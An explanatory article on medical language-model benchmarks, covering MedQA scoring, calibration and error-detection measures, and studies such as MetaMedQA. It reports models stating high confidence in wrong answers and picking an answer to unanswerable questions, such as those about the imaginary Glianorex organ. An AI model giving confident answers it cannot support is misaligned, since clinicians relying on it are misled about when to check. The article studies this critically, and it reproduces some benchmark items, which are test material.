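# Self-monitoring and rigid reasoning in medical AI that answers exam questions correctly

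## What does a high score on medical exam questions show?

A large language model ("model" for short) is an AI system that learns from text and answers in text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models, and doctors and patients now ask them medical questions. Researchers have mostly judged the models' medical ability with multiple-choice questions from licensing exams, which medical graduates must pass to practise. The best system that researchers tried on the American questions in 2020 got 36.7% right, and in 2026 a model got 97.4%.

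Doctors need more than right answers, though. They also rely on self-monitoring, or metacognition, to recognize which of their own answers are likely to be wrong, and on the flexibility to drop a familiar pattern when a patient does not fit it. A model with a very high score might still lack both abilities. In 2024 and 2025, several research groups argued that models were weak in these respects and that exam scores did not reveal these weaknesses. Judging that argument requires knowing how the scores are produced.

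### How a medical benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to score and compare models. The standard one in medicine is MedQA, introduced in 2020. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team collected questions from real and mock exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, all free to read online. "MedQA" now usually means the American part, 12,723 questions in English. The team removed duplicates, shuffled the answer options and randomly deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving one right answer and three distractors, which are plausible but wrong. They kept 1,273 questions for testing. Nearly all the questions are vignettes, short written patient cases that end by asking for a diagnosis, a test or a treatment.

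Here is an invented example, shorter than most:

> A 24-year-old man has had abdominal pain for 18 hours. It began around the navel and has moved to the lower right side. He feels sick, his temperature is 38.2 °C, and his lower right abdomen is tender. What is the most likely cause?
>
> (A) inflamed gallbladder; (B) kidney stone; (C) appendicitis; (D) inflamed Meckel's diverticulum, a small pouch on the intestine that some people have from birth

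The right answer is C. The model returns a letter, and a program compares it with the answer key. The score, called accuracy, is the share of questions the model gets right. The program can mark a correct answer wrong because of how the model wrote it. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed this in early trials for *Medmarks*, which ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. Even GPT-5.1, then one of OpenAI's leading models, sometimes wrote a paragraph when the instructions asked for a short answer. The researchers rewrote the program to accept the letter, the text of the option, or both.

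In a test like this, somebody has already gathered the facts. One sample question from MedQA describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urinating. The text mentions his unprotected sex on a recent trip and gives the results of a urinalysis, a microscope examination and a negative culture, all of which a doctor would have had to think to ask for. A practising physician who reviewed questions for Warner and colleagues also found some in MedQA that nobody can answer as written. One depends on a photograph of a woman's nails and another on an ECG from a man with chest pain, but the data contain neither image. The proper reply is that something is missing, but it scores nothing, while a blind guess scores a point one time in four.

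The right answer is also meant to be on the list, and picking a diagnosis out of four is easier than thinking of it unprompted. Changing the list shows how much it helps. Medbullets, another set of exam-style questions, has a four-option version and a five-option version that differ only by one extra wrong answer. A model that has worked out the answer should score about the same on both. Warner and colleagues found that the extra option, combined with shuffling, could lower scores considerably, mostly in smaller models. Order alone also had an effect. On one set of 100 questions, the scores of xAI's Grok 4 varied by 11 percentage points when the team shuffled the options between runs, and by 2 points when they kept the order the same.

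Finally, the exam has no penalty for guessing. Accuracy gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer, a blank or "I don't know". A blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, and a guess between the last two candidates earns half a point, so the best policy is to answer every question, even when unsure. If an examiner subtracted a third of a point for each error, blind guessing would earn 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0 on average, the same as a blank. MedQA has no such penalty. In a clinic, errors do in effect carry penalties, and these are very unequal, since an unnecessary scan does far less harm than a burst appendix.

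### Scores near the ceiling

The 2020 score of 36.7% was not far above the 25% expected from blind guessing. Four years later, OpenAI's o1-preview reached 96%, which *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) cites as a sign that little room for improvement was left. In June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin published a comparison of newer systems in *Nature Medicine*. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that, on 500 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 90.2%. Two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, scored 89.6% and 88.4%.

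An earlier version of that study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), tested the previous models from the same three companies. GPT-5 scored 96.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 94.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 91.4%. With 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of two or three points, so chance could easily explain the gap between the first two. In the later version, Google's newer model scored 2.8 points higher than its predecessor, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's scored slightly lower. Differences of this size are mostly noise, so the lower scores are not good evidence that those two models are worse at medicine than their predecessors.

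Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Gemini's 97.4% leaves 13 errors in 500 questions, and some of those may come from faults in the questions, as with the missing photograph. Warner and colleagues describe MultiMedQA, an older suite that includes MedQA, as mostly saturated because it largely tests recall of medical knowledge, which the leading models have mastered. Their own average for MedQA is only 78.4% because it includes dozens of small models. Some exam benchmarks are still far from saturated. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set with about ten options per question, their average was below 24%.

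A high score may also partly reflect memorization, because the MedQA questions and answers have been on the open web for years and models are trained on web text. Vishwanath and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that peer reviewers raised it as an objection to the published comparison. Neither source estimates how many points memorization might add to a score.

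Exam scores still give some information about clinical performance. Kim and Yoon collected 702 results from 168 studies that had tested 85 models on clinical tasks, and compared the models' rankings on those tasks with their rankings on MedQA. The rank correlation was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. No other benchmark they examined had a higher correlation. The correlation was higher for diagnosis, treatment and medical knowledge than for communicating with patients, managing a case as a whole or extracting information. The 0.59 figure probably overstates how well MedQA predicts clinical performance, since two thirds of the "clinical" results also came from multiple-choice questions. It also covers models ranging from weak to strong, so it is of little help in choosing among models that all score above 90%.

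### The diagnosis and the confidence in it

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) divide it into monitoring, which includes judging how sure one is, and control, which means acting on that judgment by planning, changing strategy or putting in more effort. They add that AI researchers use the word loosely, often for any procedure in which a model rereads and revises its own output. The narrower sense that matters for medical safety is whether a model states less confidence and asks for help more often when its answers are wrong.

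A doctor who sees the young man in the example makes two judgments. The first is that he has appendicitis, and the second is how far to trust that diagnosis. Two doctors may agree on the diagnosis, but one is nearly certain and calls a surgeon, while the other has doubts and orders a scan or sends the patient to somebody more experienced. The choice between acting, testing further and referring depends largely on the second judgment. Liu and colleagues write that a clinical system may need to answer "I don't know" and pass the case to a clinician when the evidence conflicts, when key information about the patient is missing, or when the question lies outside the system's scope.

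Accuracy on an exam doesn't measure how well a model recognizes which of its answers may be wrong. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. One marks 15 of its answers as doubtful, and all ten errors are among them. The other expresses the same confidence in all 100 answers. A doctor could catch the first model's errors by checking 15 answers, but would have to check all 100 from the second.

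### Familiar methods and the water jars

The other supposed weakness, inflexible reasoning, has a longer history in psychology. It means applying a familiar solution because familiar cues are present, even though the case rules that solution out. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for attitude. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* credits its first demonstration to water-jar experiments that the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942.

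The task is to measure out a given amount of water with three jars of known size. The problems below come from *Mind the Trap*, a later study of mindfulness and mental rigidity that adapted some of its material from Luchins. People first solve a series of problems by filling jar B, then pouring from it to fill jar A once and jar C twice, and then the problems change.

| Stage | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Goal | B − A − 2C gives | Shortest method |
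|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | B − A − 2C |
| A shortcut exists | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| The old method fails | 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | 9 | A − C |

At the second stage, people tend to keep using the long method although a single subtraction would work. At the third, those who had the earlier practice take longer to find the answer or never find it. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a review of this work, reports that people who think aloud during the task keep starting with the wrong element even while looking for another method.

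The second row can mislead anyone who tests models, because somebody who works the problem out afresh and somebody who repeats the drill both get 20. A marker who sees only the answers can't tell them apart there, but can in the third row. A medical version would add a sentence to the invented vignette saying that surgeons removed the man's appendix two years ago. That all but excludes appendicitis and makes an inflamed Meckel's diverticulum, which can feel just the same, the best of the four options. Anyone who matches "navel, then lower right, with fever" to "appendicitis" will still choose C.

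Luchins's subjects had picked up their habit minutes before, whereas experts' habits take years to form. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* treats expert habits as a long-term version of the same effect and remarks that most errors doctors make do not stem from inadequate medical knowledge. The danger is that a doctor who sees a familiar pattern will settle on a diagnosis too early. A doctor who doesn't notice that the appendix is gone may prepare the patient for the wrong operation instead of ordering another test or asking a colleague. For a model, the counterpart of those years of practice would be its training text, where pain that moves from the navel to the lower right very often turns out to be appendicitis.

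### A strong claim and a weak one

Three papers brought these concerns into the debate about medical AI. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager and colleagues, 2024) tested models on real hospital cases that they had to work up step by step, instead of reading a finished vignette. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot and colleagues, 2025) introduced MetaMedQA, a modified exam that tests whether models recognise questions they cannot answer. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduced mARC-QA, a set of 100 questions in which the familiar pattern leads to a wrong answer.

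People who cite this work often confuse two claims. The stronger one, which Griot and colleagues make in their title, is that models lack the abilities in question. That claim covers particular models at a particular time, and a newer model can disprove it by giving lower confidence ratings when its answers are wrong or by abandoning a pattern that doesn't fit the case. Liu and colleagues describe the evidence on models in general as mixed, with some studies reporting behaviour that resembles metacognition and others finding that models judge their own confidence poorly.

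The weak claim is that exam scores do not measure self-monitoring or flexibility, whether or not models have them. Much of the support for it comes from how exams are scored. Accuracy does not reflect a model's confidence, and a model gets no credit for declining to answer but full credit for applying a familiar pattern that happens to fit. This remains true as models improve. The weak claim could still matter little in practice if models that do well on exams also reliably did well on separate tests of these abilities. Exam scores would then be a fair proxy for both, but the only way to find out is to give the same models both kinds of test.

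## How can one measure whether a model knows when it is wrong?

To test self-monitoring, researchers need to compare a model's confidence in each answer with whether that answer is correct. An exam such as MedQA provides the answer key, but researchers have to obtain the confidence figures separately. There are four common ways to do this, and they can give different figures for the same answer.

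### Four ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest way is to ask the model to answer a question and then give its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Some researchers ask for the confidence in a second step, after showing the model its earlier answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does this with ten phrases instead of numbers, ranging from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Asking requires no access to a model's internals, so it works with any model, including commercial ones whose makers keep those internals secret.

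A model's stated confidence is a flawed measure because the model generates it as text, and models give certain numbers far more often than others. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 for 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right. When the researchers changed the scale to run from 60 to 100, the replies still clustered near the top. A scale from 0 to 20 worked somewhat better by their measure.

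Another way is to read the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. When the next token is the letter of an answer, the probability of that letter can serve as the model's confidence in that answer. Researchers can also ask the model whether a given answer is correct and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026).

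Token probabilities give a finely graded measure of confidence from a single run, but only if the model's owner releases them. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) requested the five most likely tokens at the point where OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave its answer, but OpenAI's service returned only one for 758 of 915 diagnostic cases. The probabilities they obtained separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the confidence the model stated when asked. When answers are longer than a letter, researchers usually average over all the tokens. That average depends partly on how common the wording is, so a correct answer in unusual words can get a low score.

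Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and use the share of replies that agree, called sample consistency, as a measure of its confidence. The replies can differ because models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If 12 of 15 replies to the invented vignette are "appendicitis", the confidence is 80%. Kim and colleagues, who introduced mARC-QA, used this method with 15 repeats per question.

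Asking a model the same question several times and comparing its answers requires no access to the model's internals, and it often works well. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) compared several methods on 1,810 clinical questions. The best overall, which is closely related to sample consistency, measures how widely the replies are spread across the answer options. It used ten full replies per question, which is expensive, and slow when a doctor is waiting. It also assumes that a model's answers vary when they are wrong, which is not always true.

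The last way is to train a probe. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, from which it derives the next token. A probe is a small separate program, often just a weighted sum of those numbers, that learns to predict whether an answer is right. Training one requires an answer key, a model whose internals are open, and hidden states from several hundred answers that somebody has already marked. A probe may also learn peculiarities of the questions it trained on. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) found that probes transferred well from one medical specialty to another but much less well from MedQA to a different medical exam.

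Testoni and Calixto tested a method for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Their program used only the written steps, counting tokens, self-directed questions and occurrences of "Wait". It needed marked answers for training but no hidden states. On the two models they tried, it separated right from wrong answers less well than repetition did, but used a fraction of the computation.

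### Two models with the same exam score

Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 questions right and give a confidence figure for every answer. Model A gives 90% every time. Model B gives 95% on 80 questions and gets them all right. It gives 60% on the other 20 and gets 10 right. Which model is better depends on which of three common measures is used.

The Brier score comes from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier on weather forecasts. Let c be the confidence in an answer, written as a fraction, and let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average squared gap between the two over all N answers:

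Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − a)²

Zero is perfect, and a model that gave 50% to everything would score 0.25. Each of A's right answers adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so its score is (90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81)/100 = 0.09. For B the sum is 80 × 0.0025 + 10 × 0.16 + 10 × 0.36 = 5.4, which makes the score 0.054. B does better. (Some papers, including that of Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, use a version that adds up the squared gaps for every option and runs from 0 to 2. Its values are not comparable with these.)

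Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers n in each bin:

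ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

All of A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so its ECE is 0. B's answers fall into two bins, and its ECE is 0.8 × |1.00 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.06, so A does better by this measure.

Neither formula asks directly whether the wrong answers have lower confidence than the right ones, which is error discrimination. AUROC2 does. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the 2 marks a judgment about one's own answers, as opposed to a judgment about the patient. It has a simple meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC2 is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

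AUROC2 = P(c of right > c of wrong) + ½ × P(c of right = c of wrong)

For A, every pair is a tie, so the result is 0.5, the same as chance. B has 90 × 10 = 900 pairs. In 800 of them, the right answer has 95% and the wrong one 60%. In the other 100, both have 60%, and each tie counts as half. The result is (800 + 50)/900, or about 0.94.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
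| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.09 | 0.054 |
| ECE (0 is best) | 0 | 0.06 |
| AUROC2 (1 is best) | 0.5 | 0.94 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which ten of its answers are wrong. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) uses a similar pair of models to show that expected calibration error (ECE) can give a better score to the less useful model.

B's fault is also much easier to repair. A researcher with enough marked answers could change its 95% confidence ratings to 100% and its 60% ratings to 50%. This would reduce the ECE to 0, and AUROC2 would stay at 0.94 because the order of the answers wouldn't change. Relabelling can't separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because A gives every answer the same confidence.

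Real models can also score well on one measure and poorly on another. In Testoni and Calixto's comparison, the smallest model had the best AUROC2 overall but was among the worst for both accuracy and calibration.

### Handing doubtful cases to a clinician

In practice, a hospital can use a model's confidence figures for deferral, which means accepting answers at or above a set threshold and sending the rest to a clinician. The results are measured by coverage, which is the share of answers accepted, and by the accuracy of those answers.

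With a threshold of 90%, Model B has a coverage of 80%, and all 80 accepted answers are right. A clinician who reviews the other 20 will see every error. If the clinician gets 18 of those 20 cases right, the final total is 98 correct out of 100. With Model A, the same threshold accepts every answer, including the ten errors, and any higher threshold rejects every answer. Reviewing 20 of Model A's answers at random would catch only two of the errors on average.

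The confidence threshold below which a person should review an answer depends on how the harm of a missed error compares with the effort of a review. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a review, an answer is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is more than one in ten, so the threshold should be 90%. This calculation requires calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A hospital that has its own cases with known answers can do without calibration. It can test different thresholds on those cases and keep the one that gives an acceptable error rate, which requires only that wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones.

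In a comparison by Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, better calibration brought no advantage for deferral. They tested GPT-6 Sol against Jev, a system that writes no text and only assigns probabilities to listed options, on MetaMedQA, the modified exam that includes unanswerable questions. Jev was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.063 against 0.146 for GPT-6 Sol. At a threshold of 0.9, 93.4% of Jev's accepted answers were right, compared with 85.9% of GPT-6 Sol's, but that threshold accepted 53% of Jev's answers and 93% of GPT-6 Sol's. When a stricter threshold accepted about half of GPT-6 Sol's answers, 94.2% of them were right, much the same as for Jev.

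### How a high score flatters calibration

A model that gave 100% confidence to every answer would show no self-monitoring. But if it got 97.4% of the questions right, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on MedQA, its ECE would be only 0.026. Mishra and colleagues note that researchers generally regard an ECE below 0.05 as good calibration. If the same model got 60% right on a harder exam, its ECE would be 0.40, although it reported its confidence in the same way. Its AUROC2 would be 0.5 on both exams.

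The Brier score has a similar weakness, and a standard way of splitting it into three parts shows why. If p is the share of right answers, then:

Brier score = miscalibration − separation + p × (1 − p)

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each group of answers. Separation measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy. The sum is 0 − 0 + 0.09 = 0.09 for Model A and 0.004 − 0.040 + 0.09 = 0.054 for Model B. The last term depends only on accuracy, and it falls from 0.09 when a model gets 90% right to about 0.025 when it gets 97.4% right. A model can therefore improve its Brier score just by learning more medicine, so Brier scores from exams of different difficulty are weak evidence of which model monitors itself better.

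High accuracy causes a different problem for AUROC2, which is less reliable when there are few errors. Gemini made only 13, so a few unusual ones could change its result noticeably. A good overall score can also hide overconfidence on particular kinds of cases. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) had a small OpenAI model choose between Alzheimer-type decline and depression in invented cases. The model made only seven errors in 108 trials, and its AUROC2 was a respectable 0.88. But when moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline came with conflicting clues, it was right 44% of the time and its confidence averaged 73%. The exact gap is uncertain because there were only nine such trials, built from three vignettes.

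AUROC2 can itself depend on how well a model does the task. Psychologists have a measure meant to remove this influence, the ratio meta-d'/d' from signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer tells two kinds of case apart. Take a doctor who must decide whether patients are ill. The hit rate H is the share of ill patients the doctor calls ill, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of healthy patients the doctor calls ill. With z standing for the conversion of a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve:

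d' = z(H) − z(F)

If H is 84% and F is 16%, d' is about 1 − (−1) = 2. Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the doctor's pattern of confidence ratings. If the ratio of meta-d' to d' is 1, the doctor's confidence reflected as much information as the decisions did. If meta-d' were 1.5, the ratio would be 0.75, meaning that the doctor's confidence reflected less information than the decisions did.

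The ratio of meta-d' to d' suits tasks with two possible answers, such as ill or healthy, but most medical questions put to models are not of this kind. Cacioli explains that for open questions, researchers have to compute d' from the table of confidence against correctness. Meta-d' comes from the same table, so the ratio ends up near 1 regardless of how well the model monitors itself. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper ranked models by this ratio. Cacioli has since withdrawn those rankings, but the survey by Liu and colleagues still reports them. Dai and Wang also compute d' from confidence and correctness, which weakens their evidence for the 0-to-20 scale but not their finding that models favour a few round numbers.

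Cacioli now uses a measure that works with any number of options. It is the fraction by which knowing the model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is right. This fraction is 0 for Model A and about 0.57 for Model B.

All these measures also depend on correct marking. Cacioli's original marking program missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it did not detect right answers inside longer sentences. After Cacioli corrected the marks, the model whose confidence had seemed most informative dropped from first to third of the four.

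### Errors that a model repeats

Sample consistency measures how stable an answer is, so it cannot detect an error that a model makes every time, even with better marking. In the version of the vignette where surgeons took out the man's appendix two years ago, suppose a model matches the familiar symptoms to appendicitis and gives that answer in all 15 replies. Its sample consistency is 100%, the same as if the answer were right, and asking a thousand times would not help. Inflexible reasoning could well produce such errors, because a fixed habit leads to the same answer whether or not it suits the case.

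In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) put science and trivia questions to several models. They drew 15 extra replies to each question a model got wrong, and called an error self-consistent if every reply meant the same thing. They then tested how well different methods told errors from right answers. A measure based on agreement between replies had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse. It can do worse than guessing because replies agree completely on self-consistent errors but vary on some right answers.

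The other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors. Token probabilities became much less useful, as did asking the model to check its own answer. Trained probes were affected least, but they still missed more of these errors than of inconsistent ones.

Larger models made far fewer errors that varied when a question was repeated than small models did, but about as many that stayed consistent. If that continues as models improve, repeating questions will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. The evidence comes from models released in 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and from questions outside clinical medicine.

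A second model can expose some of these errors, because different models rarely make the same ones. Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors made by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model process the first one's answers, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined its output with that of the original probe. This improved detection of self-consistent errors in every comparison they ran. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

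## Do medical models know when they are likely to be wrong?

Most models released before 2025 gave wrong medical answers almost the same confidence as right ones, and when a question had no answer, they usually chose an answer anyway. The best models of 2026 do much better, but they still state high confidence in many of their wrong answers.

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of the older models. They used 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties, plus two rewordings of each, and told the models to divide 100% among the four options. Confidence averaged 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The gap was widest for Meta's Llama 3 70B (59.5% against 53.6%), followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o (64.4% against 59.0%). Given how much GPT-4o's confidence varied, its gap corresponds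 to an AUROC2 of roughly 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Four of the weaker models were slightly more confident when wrong.

GPT-4o answered 74% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 63%, so it was underconfident overall. Its confidence also gave little indication of which answers were likely to be wrong.

### A test with unanswerable questions

In January 2025, Griot and colleagues published MetaMedQA, which includes questions that a good test-taker should decline to answer. It has 1,373 questions, most of them from MedQA, and adds two options to the usual four: "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho give its make-up:

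- 1,096 ordinary questions have their right answer among the four medical options.
- 115 questions have no right answer among those four, so the correct choice is "None of the above".
- 162 questions are unanswerable, so the correct choice is "I don't know or cannot answer". Of these, 100 are about an organ that does not exist, the Glianorex. The rest are faulty questions, some of which refer to missing images.

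*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) reprints a Glianorex question that asks who is most likely to have "Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder". Option A is a male healthcare worker with a strong family history of the disorder and known variants in a relevant gene. The other medical options describe people with fewer of these risk factors or different ones. Someone who has never heard of the disorder can guess that the examiner wants A, because family history and risk genes raise the chance of many diseases. GPT-4o chose A, which MetaMedQA counts as an error.

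In the original experiments, GPT-4o, which Hills describes as the best of the models tested, got 73.3% of all the questions right. It chose "None of the above" for 46.1% of the questions where that was correct, but "I don't know" for only six of the 162 unanswerable questions (3.7%). Griot and colleagues concluded that models lack the metacognition that reliable medical reasoning requires.

One of their own results complicates that conclusion. When the instructions warned GPT-4o that some questions might be unanswerable, it recognised between 44.4% and 51.8% of the unanswerable ones, depending on the wording. The model could evidently spot many of these questions, but did not when the instructions only asked for an answer.

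### Newer models on the same questions

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (May 2026) repeats the test with two OpenAI models, the small GPT-4.1 nano and the much stronger GPT-5.5. For each question, the models had to give an answer, state their confidence as a number, and judge whether they needed more information.

| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 56.4% | 84.9% |
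| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE (0 is best) | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| AUROC2 (1 is best) | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Recognised that the right answer was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognised that a question was unanswerable | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-4.1 nano's confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer from GPT-5.5 was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had higher confidence in about four pairs out of five. The improvement may come partly from size and partly from newer training, but a comparison of two models can't separate the two effects.

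The models look worse when judged by Brier score. GPT-4.1 nano's score was worse than the 0.246 it would have received for stating 56.4% confidence on every question. GPT-5.5 scored 0.112, only modestly better than the 0.128 it would have received for a constant 84.9%, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was still high.

About half of GPT-5.5's errors came from the 277 questions with no right medical option, which made up a fifth of the test. Calculated from the percentages, that is roughly 108 of 207 errors. On the ordinary questions, the model was right about 91% of the time.

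Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran the newer GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA in September 2026. It answered 94.6% of the ordinary questions correctly and recognised that the correct answer was missing in 73.9% of the questions where it was. But it chose "I don't know" for only 14 of the 162 unanswerable questions, or 8.6%. For the 100 questions about the Glianorex, it chose a medical option 63 times, "None of the above" 28 times and "I don't know" nine times. MetaMedQA gives no credit for "None of the above" on these questions, although it is a defensible reply to a question about an imaginary organ. Counting it as correct would raise GPT-6 Sol's score on them to only 37 out of 100.

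GPT-4.1 nano recognised three times as large a share of the unanswerable questions as GPT-6 Sol did. Better medical knowledge can't explain that, since GPT-4.1 nano is much the weaker model. The instructions are a likelier explanation:

| Model | What the instructions included | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No warning | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | A warning that some questions might be unanswerable | 44.4–51.8% |
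| GPT-4.1 nano | A request to judge whether more information was needed | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | A request to judge whether more information was needed | 56.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | No warning | 8.6% |

Asking a model to judge whether information is missing hints that some may be. This is still a guess, because nobody has yet given GPT-6 Sol the same instructions as GPT-5.5, but it fits the large effect that a warning had on GPT-4o. If it is right, the last row of the earlier table partly measures how a model interprets its task, since a model may assume, as people who sit exams do, that every question has an answer.

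GPT-6 Sol's confidence was about as informative as GPT-5.5's, with an AUROC2 of 0.801, but it was much too high, averaging 97.3% when only 82.7% of the answers were right. Of its 237 errors, 180 had a confidence of at least 90%. At least 121 of those 180 were on questions without a right medical option, because GPT-6 Sol made only 59 errors on the ordinary questions.

GPT-6 Sol's low confidence ratings were usually justified. It rated its confidence below 90% on about 93 answers, and 57 of those were wrong. Of the answers rated between 80% and 90%, only 41% were right. A doctor who took "85%" at face value would therefore trust the answer far too much, but could still learn to treat any rating below 90% as a warning.

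The same authors tested GPT-6 Sol on sets without trick questions. Its AUROC2 was 0.768 on 915 difficult diagnostic cases and 0.732 on PubMedQA. In PubMedQA, a model reads the summary of a medical study, without its conclusions, and answers a research question with "yes", "no" or "maybe" (the evidence is inconclusive). "Maybe" was the correct answer to 55 of the 500 questions, and GPT-6 Sol gave it for 14 of those 55. This time the instructions explained what "maybe" meant, so the model had less reason to assume that there was a definite answer. However, some of the labels are debatable, since a single human annotator agreed with them only 78.0% of the time, about as often as the model did.

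### Differences between fields of medicine

A model may judge itself well in one field of medicine and badly in another. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences using MedMCQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The test used 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered and explained its choice, then rated the answer from 0 to 100 in a separate step.

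| Model | Right answers | ECE (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but the second-worst calibration, because it was overconfident. GPT-5 nano was nearly six points less accurate but had about the same calibration. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to calibration, even among models from the same period.

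The differences between specialties were larger. The average ECE over the six models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that the training text may cover skin disease better, and that questions in preventive medicine may have less clear-cut answers.

A simpler explanation is that the specialties differed in difficulty. The models were most accurate on skin and least accurate on social and preventive medicine, and high accuracy by itself lowers an overconfident model's ECE. The researchers did not control for difficulty, and ECE alone can't rule this explanation out. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance also raises every ECE somewhat. The prompt may have added more noise by asking the models to rate the "uncertainty" of an answer on a scale where 100 meant "definitely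 certain".

Testoni and Calixto avoided some of these problems by estimating confidence from repeated answers, so a model's tendency to state certain numbers did not affect the results. They also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, as well as calibration. They tested ten open models in eleven specialties, and none was consistently best. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was right about 89% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B about 85%, but Llama was better calibrated.

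The models did worst on questions about surgical and other procedures. Further training on medical text had improved OpenBioLLM-70B's answers without making its confidence more useful. It was the most accurate model on these questions, with 71.5% right, but it also had the worst calibration and the worst error discrimination.

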